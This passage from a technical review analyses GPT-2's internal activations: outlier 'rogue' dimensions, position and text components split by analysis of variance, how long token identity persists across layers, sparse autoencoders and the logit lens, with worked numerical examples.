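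By contrast, *Basic facts about language model internals*, from the AI safety company Conjecture, reports that setting outlier dimensions to zero has a large effect on the loss, the error that training minimises. Sun and colleagues cite earlier work in which zeroing outlier weights in layer normalisation badly damaged GPT-2. After GPT-2 is fine-tuned for a classification task, a simple threshold on one outlier dimension can classify nearly as well as the whole model.

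These findings can all be true. Zeroing a weight changes a coordinate at every position, and the effects can build up over several layers. Zeroing massive values changes only the first token, and the last-layer test measures only the direct effect on the output. The rogue dimensions may therefore affect GPT-2's internal computation even though they have little direct effect on the final prediction.

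### Four repairs

Timkey and van Schijndel compared four ways of correcting for rogue dimensions, using 4,577 word pairs that people had rated for similarity or relatedness. They averaged each word's activations over 200 to 500 Wikipedia sentences, computed the similarity of each pair, and correlated the results with the human ratings.

| Repair | Procedure | Agreement with human ratings in GPT-2 |
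|---|---|---|
| Mean subtraction | Subtract the average activation | Better in most layers, but not the last |
| Standardisation | Subtract the average, then divide each coordinate by its standard deviation | Better in every layer, and the best repair overall |
| Removal of top components | Subtract the average and the seven leading principal components | Generally better, but still poor in the last layer |
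| Rank correlation | Replace each value by its rank within its own vector | Better in every layer, though often less so than with standardisation |

Mean subtraction fails in the last layer because the rogue dimensions there have a large variance as well as a large mean. Suppose one coordinate has a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 50, and the other 767 each have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. After mean subtraction, the first coordinate has an average square of 2,500 and the others have a combined average of 767, so the first still makes up 77 percent of the average squared length. The average cosine is now about 0, but the cosine of a pair of activations still depends mainly on whether both lie on the same side of the mean in that one coordinate.

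Dividing by the standard deviation cuts the coordinate's share to 1 part in 768. Ranking also limits its influence, because a coordinate with the highest value in both vectors adds only about 0.004 to their rank correlation. Removing the leading principal components should deal with high variance too, so it is surprising that this fails in GPT-2's last layer. Timkey and van Schijndel tried removing other numbers of components, but the results didn't improve much, and they don't explain why.

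The difference between removing a mean and evening out the variances may also explain why two papers disagree about whether centring clusters makes GPT-2's activations isotropic. *Isotropy in the Contextual Embedding Space* (Cai, Huang and colleagues, 2021) found that GPT-2 small's activations tend to form two separate clusters, and that the average cosine falls close to 0 once each cluster is centred on its own mean. The first token is an obvious candidate for one of these clusters because its activations are so long and so nearly parallel. *A Cluster-based Approach for Improving Isotropy* (2021) also centred clusters of activations, but found that GPT-2 remained far from isotropic, unlike BERT and RoBERTa. The second paper suggests that the results conflict because Cai and colleagues measured isotropy by cosine.

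The arithmetic supports this explanation. Centring makes the average inner product 0, no matter how uneven the variances are, but a measure that compares the spread in different directions would still detect a rogue dimension.

Rogue dimensions obscure both word meaning and token identity in GPT-2's cosine similarities. With the original cosines, agreement with human ratings collapses in the last layer, but after standardisation the later layers agree with the ratings about as well as the middle ones. Activations of the same word in different contexts seem no more similar than activations of random words when all 768 coordinates are included. After Timkey and van Schijndel removed five coordinates, they were clearly more similar.

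These tests don't show that standardisation removes the effect of position, because each word vector was averaged over hundreds of sentences and so mixed many positions. The helix also spreads over dozens of coordinates, and dividing each by its standard deviation doesn't remove its dependence on position. Standardisation therefore cannot replace subtracting the position and token components.

### How far rogue dimensions are a position effect

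If rogue dimensions came entirely from the position vectors, correcting for position would be enough. There is some evidence that they do in BERT and RoBERTa, two masked language models, which learn to fill in hidden words using the text on either side. Luo, Kulmizev and Mao (2020), in *Positional Artefacts Propagate Through Masked Language Model Embeddings*, found that coordinate 557 has the lowest value in 96.6 percent of BERT's vectors. Among BERT's position vectors, it is the lowest coordinate only in the first, where it stands out strongly. In RoBERTa, coordinate 588 is the highest in every vector they examined and in 99.8 percent of the position vectors from the fourth onwards. Setting the outliers to zero made both models' activations close to isotropic and improved agreement with human ratings of sentence similarity on all seven datasets.

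Luo and colleagues also trained two RoBERTa models from scratch, one with position vectors and one without. Only the model with position vectors developed outliers. But the other model had no information about word order, and its perplexity was 354, compared with 4.3 for the first, so it may lack outliers because it learned so little. The same experiment would be more informative in GPT-2, whose attention mask provides some information about word order even without position vectors, but Luo and colleagues left such models to future work.

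Timkey and van Schijndel found that GPT-2's rogue dimensions respond to full stops as well as to position 0, so the effect depends partly on token identity. In any study that uses the activation at the last token, two reviews may therefore look similar only because both end in a full stop.

The first token also cannot explain why ordinary activations have such high cosines with each other, because fewer than 2 percent of random pairs in 128-token passages include a first token. Most of the mean cosine must come from values that nearly all activations share, regardless of position or topic. Subtracting the mean removes these values. The plots by Timkey and van Schijndel divide tokens into those at position 0, full stops and everything else, so they do not show whether the rogue dimensions also change along the helix at later positions.

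Token frequency may also matter. In GPT-2 small's token vectors, coordinate 138 tends to be higher for common tokens, and the normalisation before the MLP steps amplifies it strongly in many layers. Its mean across the vocabulary is far from zero, as one might expect of a rogue dimension. A coordinate that tracks frequency could also respond to full stops, which are among the most common tokens. The position vectors are nearly zero in this coordinate, so if it separates the first token from the rest, the layers must have added that difference.

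It is unclear whether coordinate 138 is one of the rogue dimensions. Timkey and van Schijndel identify the main one in XLNet's last layer as number 667, but their text doesn't specify which coordinates they found in GPT-2. The ablation result is indirect evidence that 138 is not one of them in the last layer. The token vectors vary unusually widely in this coordinate, so a large value there would favour some tokens over others, and setting it to zero should noticeably change the predictions. Setting the three dominant coordinates to zero has almost no such effect. This argument doesn't apply to the middle layers, where 138 could still be among the largest. Running GPT-2 on a few hundred passages and computing each coordinate's average contribution to the cosine at each layer would show where 138 ranks.

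## Splitting activations into position, text and remainder

Anyone can read GPT-2's position vectors from its weights, but no such table exists for the later layers. By then the attention and MLP steps have mixed position with everything else, so researchers have to estimate its contribution from the activations. Song and Zhong (2023), in *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context*, do this by averaging. They run many passages of equal length through a model and, at each layer, split the activation at position t of text c into four parts:

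h(c, t) = m + pos(t) + text(c) + rem(c, t)

Here m is the overall mean at that layer and pos(t) is the position component. The text component text(c) is the average activation over all positions of text c, minus m. The remainder rem(c, t) is what is left. Statisticians call this split two-way analysis of variance and use it, for example, to separate the effects of fertiliser and soil on crop yields.

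### A worked example

In an example with one coordinate, two texts and two positions, text A has the values 10 and 4, and text B has 8 and 0. The overall mean is 5.5. The position averages are 9 and 2, so the position components are +3.5 and −3.5. The text averages are 7 and 4, so the text components are +1.5 and −1.5.

| Activation | Overall mean | Position component | Text component | Remainder |
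|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text A, first position: 10 | 5.5 | +3.5 | +1.5 | −0.5 |
| Text A, second position: 4 | 5.5 | −3.5 | +1.5 | +0.5 |
| Text B, first position: 8 | 5.5 | +3.5 | −1.5 | +0.5 |
| Text B, second position: 0 | 5.5 | −3.5 | −1.5 | −0.5 |

Squaring the entries and adding up each column gives 49 for position, 9 for text and 1 for the remainder. The squared deviations of the four activations from 5.5 add up to 59, so the variance shares are 83, 15 and 2 percent. The remainder is not zero because the value drops by 6 between the two positions in text A and by 8 in text B, while the position component drops by 7 in both.

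The shares add up to 100 percent because every text contains every position exactly once. If the texts had different lengths, each text's average would also depend on which positions it contained. For example, if text B stopped after its first position, its average would be 8 and text A's would still be 7. Text B would then have the higher average, even though its value is lower than text A's at the only position they share.

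### The position curve after each layer

Song and Zhong applied the split to GPT-2 with samples of 6,400 passages from OpenWebText and from WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. With that many passages, each position average contains very little noise, so arbitrary position labels would explain only about 0.016 percent of the variance.

The position components trace a smooth, often spiral curve in layer after layer, although the curve may collapse into fewer dimensions in the last few layers. On average over the layers, 11.4 of the 768 directions stand out from the noise on OpenWebText and 11.7 on WikiText. To measure smoothness, Song and Zhong computed the cosine between every pair of position components and expressed the resulting grid as a sum of waves, as image compression does with pixels. In GPT-2, the three lowest frequencies along each side of the grid account for 95.4 percent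 of the sum of its squared entries, and the ten lowest for 99.7 percent.

They also prove that smoothness implies low dimension. Approximating the grid with k slow waves gives an error of at most 6D/(8k)^m, where D measures how sharply the grid bends, using order-m differences between neighbouring entries. For m = 2, doubling the number of waves cuts this bound to a quarter. The theorem doesn't explain why GPT-2's grid is smooth.

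Averaging does not produce smoothness by itself. Song and Zhong trained a small transformer to add numbers written as digit strings, and its grid had visible breaks. The ten lowest frequencies accounted for only about half of the grid's squared size. When they ran GPT-2 on GitHub code instead of ordinary prose, the curve was just as smooth and had about the same dimension (11.5). A similar curve appeared even for random tokens, but that test used BLOOM, not GPT-2.

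Ning and colleagues found the same pattern with a different procedure. They scaled each activation to length 1, left out position 0, and averaged over their 128 book passages. A PCA plot of the resulting position vectors showed the wavy structure in every layer of GPT-2 (the model size is again uncertain). In the middle layers, position also formed a clear pattern in all fifteen pairwise plots of the six leading components, so the curve extends over at least six dimensions.

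Such a plot can show a clear curve even when the position component is small. Suppose position accounts for 5 percent of the variance and unrelated differences between texts account for the other 95. Averaging over 128 texts divides the unrelated variance by 128, reducing it to about 0.74 percent of the original total. Position would then make up 87 percent of the variance among the plotted averages.

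Song and Zhong show that the curve persists only partly because the residual stream carries the input forward. The average length of GPT-2's activations grows more than a hundredfold through the layers, and the activations after the first layer are nearly perpendicular to the inputs. In an activation a hundred times as long as the input, an unchanged position vector would account for less than 0.01 percent of the squared length. So the layers must either amplify the position information or write it again.

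After a later layer, the position component can therefore include anything that changes, on average, with distance from the start of the passage, not only position itself. GPT-2 computes the activation at position 5 from six tokens and the activation at position 500 from 501, so the two may differ because of the amount of context. If the texts are whole reviews instead of passages cut from longer documents, the position component will also include the effect of how reviews are typically worded at the start.

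There is some evidence that GPT-2's attention heads also treat position separately. Song and Zhong split attention scores into the contributions of each component, much as Kamoda and colleagues did for the first layer. In more than 43 percent of GPT-2's heads, the contribution from the position components alone is highest at the current position for over 80 percent of positions. Because the position components change smoothly from one position to the next, nearby positions also score highly, which directs attention to recent tokens. Song and Zhong also looked at induction heads, which find an earlier copy of the current token and attend to what followed it. In one example the position components accounted for attention to neighbouring tokens, and in another the rest of the activation accounted for attention to identical tokens.

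### What a relative norm of 0.84 means

Song and Zhong measure the size of the position component by its "relative norm". In GPT-2 this averages 0.84 over the layers on OpenWebText and 0.76 on WikiText. A relative norm of 0.84 does not mean that position explains 84 percent of the variance.

To compute the relative norm, they put the centred activations into the columns of a matrix M and the matching position components into the columns of a matrix P, then divide the largest singular value of P by that of M. The square of a matrix's largest singular value is proportional to the variance of its columns along the direction in which they vary most. So the square of the relative norm is the variance of the position components along their direction of greatest variance, divided by the same quantity for the activations. The measure ignores variance in all other directions.

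The two-by-two example has only one direction to consider, and the relative norm is √(49/59) = 0.91, already higher than the variance share of 0.83. In 768 dimensions the gap can be far larger. For example, position might have a variance of 100 in one coordinate where nothing else varies, while each of the other 767 coordinates has a variance of 1 unrelated to position. The relative norm is then 1, and position's variance share is 12 percent.

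The two quantities are linked by an exact formula:

variance share = (relative norm)² × S(P) / S(M)

S is the stable rank, the total variance divided by the variance along the strongest direction. An appendix to the 2024 revision of Song and Zhong's paper gives a stable rank of about 1.9 for GPT-2's position components. In a layer with a relative norm of 0.98, position would then account for 46 percent of the variance if the activations have a stable rank of 4, and 18 percent if their stable rank is 10.

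At GPT-2's input layer, the relative norm is at least 0.97, but the position vector accounts for only about half to two-thirds of the squared length of a typical input. The position vectors are concentrated in a few directions, while the token vectors are spread over many, so position can dominate the strongest direction without dominating the total squared length.

The relative norm, which averages 0.84, also changes greatly with depth. On OpenWebText it is 0.97 or higher from the input through layer 8, then falls to 0.84, 0.63, 0.48 and finally 0.075. So through most of the model, the direction in which activations vary most is almost entirely a position direction. A plot of the leading principal component in those layers will mainly show position, whatever the texts are about.

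The collapse in the last layer is harder to interpret. The rogue dimensions vary widely there, and if one of them varies for reasons other than position, it increases the denominator of the relative norm but not the numerator. The relative norm could therefore be 0.075 even if the position component were still substantial compared with the other 767 coordinates.

The WikiText figure of 0.76 in the paper's main table may be wrong, because the values for the individual layers average 0.86. The apparent difference between the two collections of text should therefore not be relied on.

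Song and Zhong state in the appendix that they removed the first token, which could otherwise have distorted all these numbers. If first-token activations were thirty times as long as the others, as in the earlier example, the relative norm for 128-token passages would be above 0.9 even if the other 127 positions had identical averages. Two of their results are consistent with the removal. With the first token included, a single direction would hold nearly all the variance of the position components, and their stable rank would be close to 1 instead of 1.9. The relative norm after layer 11 would also probably be much higher than 0.48, because GPT-2's first token still has massive values there. The high relative norms in the earlier layers therefore most likely come from ordinary positions.

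A variance share would have been easier to interpret. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) uses one for the outputs of attention heads. It fits each coordinate with a smooth function of position, made up of a constant, a linear term, a quadratic term and four pairs of sine and cosine waves. It then reports the fraction of the variance around the mean that this function explains, which the paper calls more conservative than testing whether position is decodable. The same fit should work for most of GPT-2's residual stream because its position curve is smooth, although the first hundred positions are irregular and may need separate averages.

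### Position and text in nearly separate directions

Song and Zhong also found that position components and text components are nearly perpendicular. Their measure of the cosine between the two is 0.051 on OpenWebText and 0.039 on WikiText.

This is a separate fact from the shares adding up to 100 percent. In the two-by-two example the shares add up although both components lie along the same single coordinate. When the components also point in different directions, the inner product of two centred activations is easier to take apart. If one ignores the remainders,

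(pos + text)·(pos′ + text′) ≈ pos·pos′ + text·text′

because the two cross terms are small. One part of the similarity then comes from position and the other from the texts.

The paper describes the cosine figure both as an average and as a maximum over all pairs, and the strength of the result depends on which is correct. A maximum of 0.05 would be very low. An average of 0.05 would be less impressive, since random directions in 768 dimensions have an average absolute cosine of about 0.03. It would still show that the text components overlap little with the position directions, because the average would be about 0.25 if both kinds of component lay in the same 11 dimensions and were otherwise unrelated.

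At the input, a text component is an average of token vectors minus the overall mean, so its separation from the position components follows from the separation between token and position vectors. The averages over layers suggest that GPT-2 largely keeps this separation as it rewrites both kinds of information.

### Whether the text clusters are topics

The text components form clusters. On OpenWebText, text components from the same cluster have an average cosine similarity of 0.44, compared with 0.10 for those from different clusters. On WikiText, the averages are 0.41 and 0.11. Song and Zhong describe the clusters as corresponding to documents or topics. Someone who believes that GPT-2 has directions for topics might take this as support.

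However, each cluster is a set of passages from the same source document. The paper's main illustration uses 32 passages of 128 tokens from each of four OpenWebText documents. Two passages from one news article share a topic, but they also share an author and layout and mention the same people and places. Showing that the clusters reflect topic would require comparing different documents about the same thing.

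Individual activations from the same document may have little in common even when the cosine between text components is 0.44. If the text component has a variance share of 5 percent, it contributes only about 0.44 × 0.05 = 0.02 to the average cosine between centred activations from two passages of one document. The value of 0.44 also depends on passage length. Suppose passages from one document share a vector of squared length 1, and each token adds unrelated variation with a squared length of 160. Averaging over 128 tokens reduces the unrelated part to 1.25, which gives a cosine of 1/2.25 = 0.44. With passages of 512 tokens, the cosine would be 0.76 for the same model and documents.

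A more serious objection is that the clusters may reflect vocabulary. If each activation includes a token component tok(w) that depends only on the current token w, then averaging over a text gives

text(c) = Σ_w [f_c(w) − f(w)] tok(w) + (average of everything else)

where f_c(w) is the fraction of the tokens in text c that are w, and f(w) is the same fraction in the whole sample. Two texts that use the same words in similar proportions will therefore have similar text components, even if GPT-2 computes nothing about their topic.

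The words responsible may have nothing to do with topic. Suppose line breaks make up 5 percent of the tokens in one document and 1 percent of the whole sample, and their token component has a length of 50. They then add a vector of length 0.04 × 50 = 2 to that document's text components, twice as much as a topic effect of length 1 at every position would add.

At the input, the clusters can only come from vocabulary. Every passage has the same average position vector, so the position vectors cancel, and the text component is exactly the weighted sum of token vectors. Song and Zhong's averages over layers appear to include this input layer. Their within-document cosine averages 0.44, with a standard deviation of 0.04 across layers. One value out of thirteen cannot lie more than √12 standard deviations from the mean, so the cosine at the input must be roughly 0.3 or higher. By the same reasoning,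 the cosine between documents is at most about 0.15. Passages from the same document are thus clearly more similar than passages from different documents before any layer has run.

This does not prove that the later clusters also come from vocabulary, since GPT-2 might replace clusters based on word counts with equally tight clusters based on topic. The average cosines cannot distinguish these possibilities, and clusters that a word count could reproduce are weak evidence that GPT-2 represents topic itself.

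One way to separate them is to subtract the token component from every activation before averaging over the text, and then check whether the clusters remain. Another is to compare activations only on words that every topic uses, such as "the", at matched positions. If "the" in one football report is closer to "the" in other football reports than to "the" in political ones, the current token cannot be the cause.

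*Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) measures how much of the variance in a transformer's activations remains once the current token and the task the model has to infer are both known. In its experiments, the two together account for most of the variance late in the context. A similar method could measure how much of the variance in GPT-2's activations topic explains beyond the current token. This would be the variance that remains when only the token is known, minus the variance that remains when both token and topic are known.

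But controlling for the current token does not fully answer the objection, because attention mixes in information from earlier tokens. An activation on "the" may contain something like a running average of the football words before it. Ruling that out would require texts on the same topic that share few content words, and texts on different topics that share many. For example, "court", "match" and "serve" occur in reports of tennis, but also in reports of trials, chess and restaurants. If activations from such a set of texts still cluster by topic, word counts cannot explain the clusters.

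Subtracting the token vector that entered the first layer would not be enough either. *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted* (2026) splits the inputs to the MLP steps of GPT-2 Medium and GPT-2 Large in roughly this way, into the original token and position vectors and a contribution from context. The split is useful for asking what a model could do with the original vectors alone. But if later layers rewrite token identity, as the near-perpendicular activations after the first layer suggest, the context part will include some of that identity.

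Token identity also affects the remainder, which Song and Zhong describe as holding token-specific information. Suppose "goal" occurs five times in a text of 100 tokens, and its token component is 20 in some coordinate where other tokens have about 0. The text component contains the average, which is 1, and the remainder contains the other 19 at each occurrence of "goal". Two activations on the same word can therefore remain similar after subtracting the overall mean, the position component and the text component.

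## How much the current token fixes

Two activations on "goal" at the same position can differ once attention has mixed in earlier tokens. If they are still very similar after six or twelve layers, texts that share only their last word will look alike throughout the model.

### One word in different contexts

*How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (Ethayarajh, 2019) measured how much a word's activations change with its context in GPT-2 small, BERT and ELMo, an older model built on recurrent networks. The texts were single sentences from a series of shared tasks on sentence similarity, and every word analyzed occurred in at least five sentences. For example, "dog" appears in one sentence about a dog running on a road and another about a dog trying to get at some bacon.

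A word's self-similarity s is the average cosine between its activations over all pairs of occurrences. It is 1 if context makes no difference to the direction of the activation. Since even unrelated activations have high cosines in GPT-2, Ethayarajh subtracted a baseline b, the average cosine between randomly chosen words in different contexts. This baseline is about 0.6 from layer 2 to layer 8 and climbs to nearly 1 in layer 12. Timkey and van Schijndel used longer passages and found somewhat lower mean cosines overall.

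The adjusted self-similarity, s − b, falls with depth in all three models. It is lowest in GPT-2, and Ethayarajh describes that model's last layer as almost maximally context-specific. Function words such as "the", "of" and "to" have some of the lowest values, although their meanings hardly vary. Ethayarajh concludes that the variety of contexts a word appears in matters more than how many meanings it has.

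The difference s − b cannot exceed 1 − b, so its maximum falls as the baseline b rises. Timkey and van Schijndel found a baseline of 0.885 in the last layer, where a word with identical activations in every context would score only 0.115. A value near zero in that layer may therefore reflect the high baseline more than the effect of context.

Dividing by the ceiling solves this problem, and the result is a variance share. Suppose every activation is scaled to length 1 and s is averaged over words in proportion to their frequency. Then s is the average squared length of the word means, and b is the squared length of the overall mean. The difference between them is the variance between words, and 1 − b is the total variance, so

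variance share of word identity = (s − b) / (1 − b)

If s is 0.95 and b is 0.90, the adjusted self-similarity is only 0.05, but word identity accounts for half of the variance.

Timkey and van Schijndel repeated Ethayarajh's measurements after removing the five coordinates that contribute most to the mean cosine in each layer. The baseline then stayed at or below 0.25 in every layer of every model, leaving ample room for self-similarity to exceed it. Self-similarity was high in all layers, including GPT-2's last, and they conclude that information about word identity persists throughout the network. This result describes GPT-2's other 763 coordinates, but the five removed may hold some token information too, since GPT-2's rogue dimensions respond to full stops.

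Ethayarajh also compares each activation in a sentence with the sentence's average activation. In most layers of GPT-2, the cosine is about the same as the baseline for random words, which seems to imply that GPT-2 has almost no text component. But the average includes the activation being compared, so the cosine should exceed the baseline even if the words have nothing special in common. For ten vectors of equal length with pairwise cosines of 0.6, the cosine of each with their average is 0.8.

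The first token probably explains why GPT-2 shows no such excess. If the first token's activation is thirty times as long as those of the other tokens, it makes up most of the average of a ten-word sentence, and the measure mainly compares the other nine words with the first. When Timkey and van Schijndel removed the five coordinates, similarity within sentences rose steadily with depth.

### What "less than 5 percent" refers to

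The best-known result in Ethayarajh's paper is that, in every layer of all three models, a static embedding (one fixed vector per word) explains on average less than 5 percent of the variance in a word's activations. This is variance among occurrences of a single word, not differences between words, so the result does not rule out a large token component.

Ethayarajh's measure is called maximum explainable variance. It puts all the activations of one word w into a matrix with singular values σ₁, σ₂ and so on, and computes

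MEV(w) = σ₁² / (σ₁² + σ₂² + …)

The measure is the fraction of the matrix's total squared size that lies along its strongest direction. The 5 percent figure is left after subtracting the same ratio for randomly chosen words. Before that subtraction, GPT-2 averages about 30 percent in layers 2 to 11.

The published values suggest that the calculation also subtracted each word's mean vector, as principal component analysis normally does. For vectors of equal length, the ratio as printed can't be lower than their average cosine. In ELMo's input layer, a word has the same vector in every context, so the ratio should be exactly 1. In BERT's layer 11, even random tokens have a mean cosine of about 0.5, so the ratio for a single word should be at least that high. Yet Ethayarajh reports unadjusted averages below 5 percent for all layers of both models. Subtracting the mean first would make such low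 values possible. The measure would then show how much of the variation among a word's occurrences lies along a single line, and would exclude the mean, which is the obvious choice for a static vector.

An artificial example shows how little we can learn about the token component from such a number. Suppose "goal" and "vote" are equally common, and one coordinate is +10 for every "goal" and −10 for every "vote". Context changes 20 other coordinates independently, each with a variance of 1. The variance between the words is 100 and the variance within them is 20, so the token accounts for 83 percent of the total. Once a word's mean is subtracted, the strongest direction accounts for 5 percent of the variance that remains within that word.

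The 30 percent for GPT-2 may come mostly from first tokens. Timkey and van Schijndel found nearly parallel activations at position 0 in the same layers, 2 to 11. If a word begins even one of its sentences, that unusually large activation dominates the variation among its occurrences and pushes the ratio towards 1. The average would be 30 percent if about three words in ten began a sentence at least once and the rest had ratios near zero. A large random sample of words almost always includes some first tokens, so its ratio would also be high, which would explain Ethayarajh's observation that many words fall below the baseline.

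### The token component's variance share

Neither Ethayarajh nor Timkey and van Schijndel report how much of the total variance token identity accounts for in each layer of GPT-2. The variance-share formula would give this figure if activations were grouped by vocabulary item instead of by position.

Noise is a bigger problem here than it is for position, because most vocabulary items are rare. In a sample of a million activations that covers 30,000 different tokens, arbitrary labels would explain about 3 percent of the variance. Comparing pairs of activations avoids this bias:

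variance share of the token = average of (h − m)·(h′ − m) / average of |h − m|²

Here m is the overall mean, and h and h′ are activations on the same token in two unrelated texts, with tokens sampled in proportion to their frequency. The noise in one text is unrelated to the noise in the other, so it averages out.

As with position, the sample should exclude position 0 and consist of passages cut at random from longer documents. In whole texts, capitalised words like "The" are more common at the start, so part of the position component would count as a token effect. The share is worth computing again with standardised coordinates, to limit the influence of rogue dimensions.

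The token's share of the variance at the input can be roughly estimated from the weights. Each input is the sum of a token vector and a position vector, so if tokens and positions are independent, their shares add up to 100 percent. The position vector supplies roughly half or more of a typical input's squared length, and part of the token vector's length comes from a mean that all tokens share, which adds no variance. The token's share is therefore at most about half when the texts fill all 1,024 positions. It should be higher in 128-token passages, where the position vectors vary less.

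### Stored token vectors in sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) provide indirect evidence about the later layers. An SAE is a network that learns a large dictionary of vectors, called entries, and rebuilds each activation as a sum of a few of them. In *Tokenized SAEs*, Dooms and Wilhelm (2025) observe that many entries in SAEs for GPT-2 do little more than reproduce common single tokens, and they estimate the share at 35 to 45 percent in one widely used public set.

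Their remedy is to give the SAE a separate table with one learned vector for each vocabulary item. If a is the activation on token t, the reconstruction becomes

â = W f(a) + b + L(t)

where f(a) lists the strengths of the active entries, W contains the dictionary vectors, b is a constant vector, and L(t) is the table's vector for the current token. An ordinary SAE lacks only the last term. L(t) is close in purpose to a token component, but training chooses it to work well alongside the dictionary, so it need not equal the average activation on t minus the overall mean.

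In layer 8 of GPT-2 small, SAEs with the table, which stores a vector for each token, reconstruct activations as well as ordinary SAEs while using about 25 percent fewer active entries. Dooms and Wilhelm also trained both kinds on layers 5 to 11. The SAEs with the table reached the ordinary SAEs' final error six to ten times faster, and their advantage did not shrink with depth. This suggests that the current token does not matter much less in later layers.

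The table adds 50,257 vectors, however, and any SAE might improve with that many more, as a reader objected under Dooms and Wilhelm's 2024 post on the method. Dooms and Wilhelm replied that an SAE with about 6,000 dictionary entries and the table does better than an ordinary one with about 49,000 entries, so the number of vectors alone doesn't explain the gain. But they had trained the large SAE on only 130 million tokens, and it was still improving slightly faster than the small one at the end. The table also has the advantage of receiving the correct token as an input, whereas an ordinary SAE has to infer it from the activation.

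A 25 percent reduction in active entries does not equal a 25 percent share of the variance, because some entries account for much more of an activation than others. Dooms and Wilhelm also divide the squared reconstruction error by the activation's squared length, which includes the overall mean, instead of by the variance.

In the same discussion, they test more directly whether the token component survives. They took the last activation of a 128-token prompt and found which of the 50,257 table vectors had the highest cosine with it. It belonged to the correct token 98 percent of the time in layer 5 and 88 percent in layer 10. When they replaced the table vectors with the activations that GPT-2 produces for each token directly after a start-of-text marker, accuracy was only 35 to 77 percent. Evidently, a token's effect in ordinary text differs somewhat from its effect on its own.

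The token component can be small and still allow 98 percent accuracy. If the rest of the variation were spread evenly over 768 dimensions and the token components pointed in unrelated directions, a variance share of about 5 percent would be enough to pick the right token out of 50,257 with that accuracy. Real tokens have near-duplicates, such as "The" with and without a preceding space, and a typical table vector has a cosine of 0.89 with its nearest neighbour. Telling two vectors that similar apart with the same accuracy would take a share of about 9 percent. These figures are rough because GPT-2's variance is far from even. The test shows that the current token consistently affects the activations in layers 5 to 10, but this effect could account for 10 percent of the variance or 60 percent.

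The tokens just before the current one also matter. Dooms and Wilhelm ran GPT-2 small on only the last few tokens of a text and used cosine similarity to compare the resulting activation with the one from the full text. The last three tokens were generally enough to approximate the full-text activation well in every layer. The shared mean inflates these cosines, so they understate how much the rest of the text contributes. Still, two reviews that both end in "of the film" may have similar activations because of the whole phrase, and matching only the final token would not reveal this.

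### Why counting dictionary entries can mislead

The share of SAE entries that respond to single tokens partly reflects the training data. Some short token sequences occur more than a million times as often as others, so an SAE reduces its average error by using entries for the common ones. Dooms and Wilhelm found that reconstruction error falls as token frequency rises, which is consistent with SAEs partly memorising common tokens.

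Position shows more clearly that the number of entries is a poor measure of the size of an effect. Chughtai and Lau (2024), in *Understanding positional features in layer 0 SAEs*, studied an SAE trained on the vectors that enter GPT-2 small's first layer. These vectors contain no context yet, so they could generate every combination of token and position. For each entry, they averaged its strength over all tokens at each position and used the highest average as its position score.

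Only about 50 of the dictionary's 24,576 entries (0.2 percent) had a substantial score, even though position makes up about half of a typical input. The SAE's constant vector can represent the part that all positions share, and the rest follows a smooth curve that a few dozen entries can represent. Tokens need many more entries because there are 50,257 of them, and their vectors point in many directions.

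Each position entry responds to a range of neighbouring positions, but the first few positions have their own entries. Position entries and token entries are almost completely separate. Chughtai and Lau do not expect this separation to last in later layers, where attention mixes the two kinds of information.

Their SAE was trained on texts of at most 128 tokens, and it made systematic errors beyond that length. Entries for early positions activated again at later ones, and some token entries activated on the wrong tokens. For example, an entry for arrows also activated on the fragment "leep" late in a text. If an SAE was trained only on short texts, a researcher who uses its entries to compare long texts may therefore mistake an effect of position for a shared token, or even for a shared subject.

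### Why the input token seems to disappear

One influential experiment appears to show that GPT-2 discards the current token almost at once. In *interpreting GPT*, nostalgebraist (2020) applied the model's final step, which scores each possible next token, to activations from earlier layers. This method, known as the logit lens, shows which tokens score highest after any layer.

In the largest GPT-2, which has 48 layers, the top-scoring tokens after the early layers were sometimes nonsense and sometimes plausible guesses about the next word, but almost never the current token. After a single layer, the distribution of scores already looked more like the final prediction than like the input. nostalgebraist had expected a gradual change from input to output, but suggested that GPT-2 instead converts its inputs into predictions immediately and then refines them.

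However, the logit lens measures only how well an activation lines up with the original token vectors. If the first layers write the token's identity in a new direction, the lens won't detect it, but a probe or a table of learned vectors still can. This would reconcile the logit-lens result with the 98 percent accuracy that Dooms and Wilhelm report for layer 5, although their SAEs were for GPT-2 small. *Single-Token Features as Extreme Monosemanticity* (2026) also reports a sharp early change in GPT-2 small and finds that SAE entries for single tokens concentrate in layer 0.

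GPT-2 uses the same vectors to embed tokens and to score predictions, as Knittel, Gangavarapu and colleagues (2024) point out in *GPT-2 Through the Lens of Vector Symbolic Architectures*. Any part of the original token vector that remains after the last layer therefore raises the score for repeating the current token. This is a good reason for GPT-2 to stop representing the token in its original direction, and the layers must add enough to outweigh whatever remains.

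The layers don't necessarily have to remove the original token's vector, because the later activations are so long that even an intact token vector, like an intact position vector, would be a tiny fraction of the total. Knittel and colleagues suggest that constant vectors built into the layers help dilute it. The constant in the last attention step is especially long and nearly perpendicular to the token vectors, so it can dilute the original token without favouring any particular prediction.

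nostalgebraist later softened the claim in an addendum. When the plots showed where the current token ranked among all 50,257 candidates, it often stayed in the hundreds or thousands, well above the middle. In one passage, the rare word "plasma" remained highly ranked through many layers, perhaps because GPT-2 needed to copy it later. Three commas in another passage had very different ranks, so the effect depends on context as well as on the token. These observations come from a handful of passages.

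The logit lens is also sensitive to how the layers represent information. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) found that the logit lens fails to produce plausible predictions for BLOOM and GPT-Neo, two other language models. Even where it seems to work, a feature's representation may change from one layer to the next. If the input token is missing from the top scores, that is therefore good evidence that its representation has changed, but weak evidence that the token component has become small.

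### Recovering the text exactly

In principle, GPT-2's activations retain the whole text up to the current token, not only the token itself. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that, with probability 1, models of this type give different texts different activations at the last token.

The proof treats the squared distance between two texts' last activations as a function of the model's parameters. This function is real-analytic, which means that a convergent power series describes it around every point, so it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero. Nikolaou and colleagues rule out the first case by constructing parameters that give the two texts different activations. They then use the fact that training starts from random parameters, which almost surely fall outside that set, and show that a finite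 number of gradient-descent steps can't move the parameters into it.

Computers round numbers, so two activations could still coincide in practice. Nikolaou and colleagues made billions of comparisons across six models and found no collisions. In every layer of GPT-2 small, the smallest distance between two texts' activations was far above one millionth, their threshold for a collision. This distance grew with depth, which may be partly due to the increasing norm of the activations.

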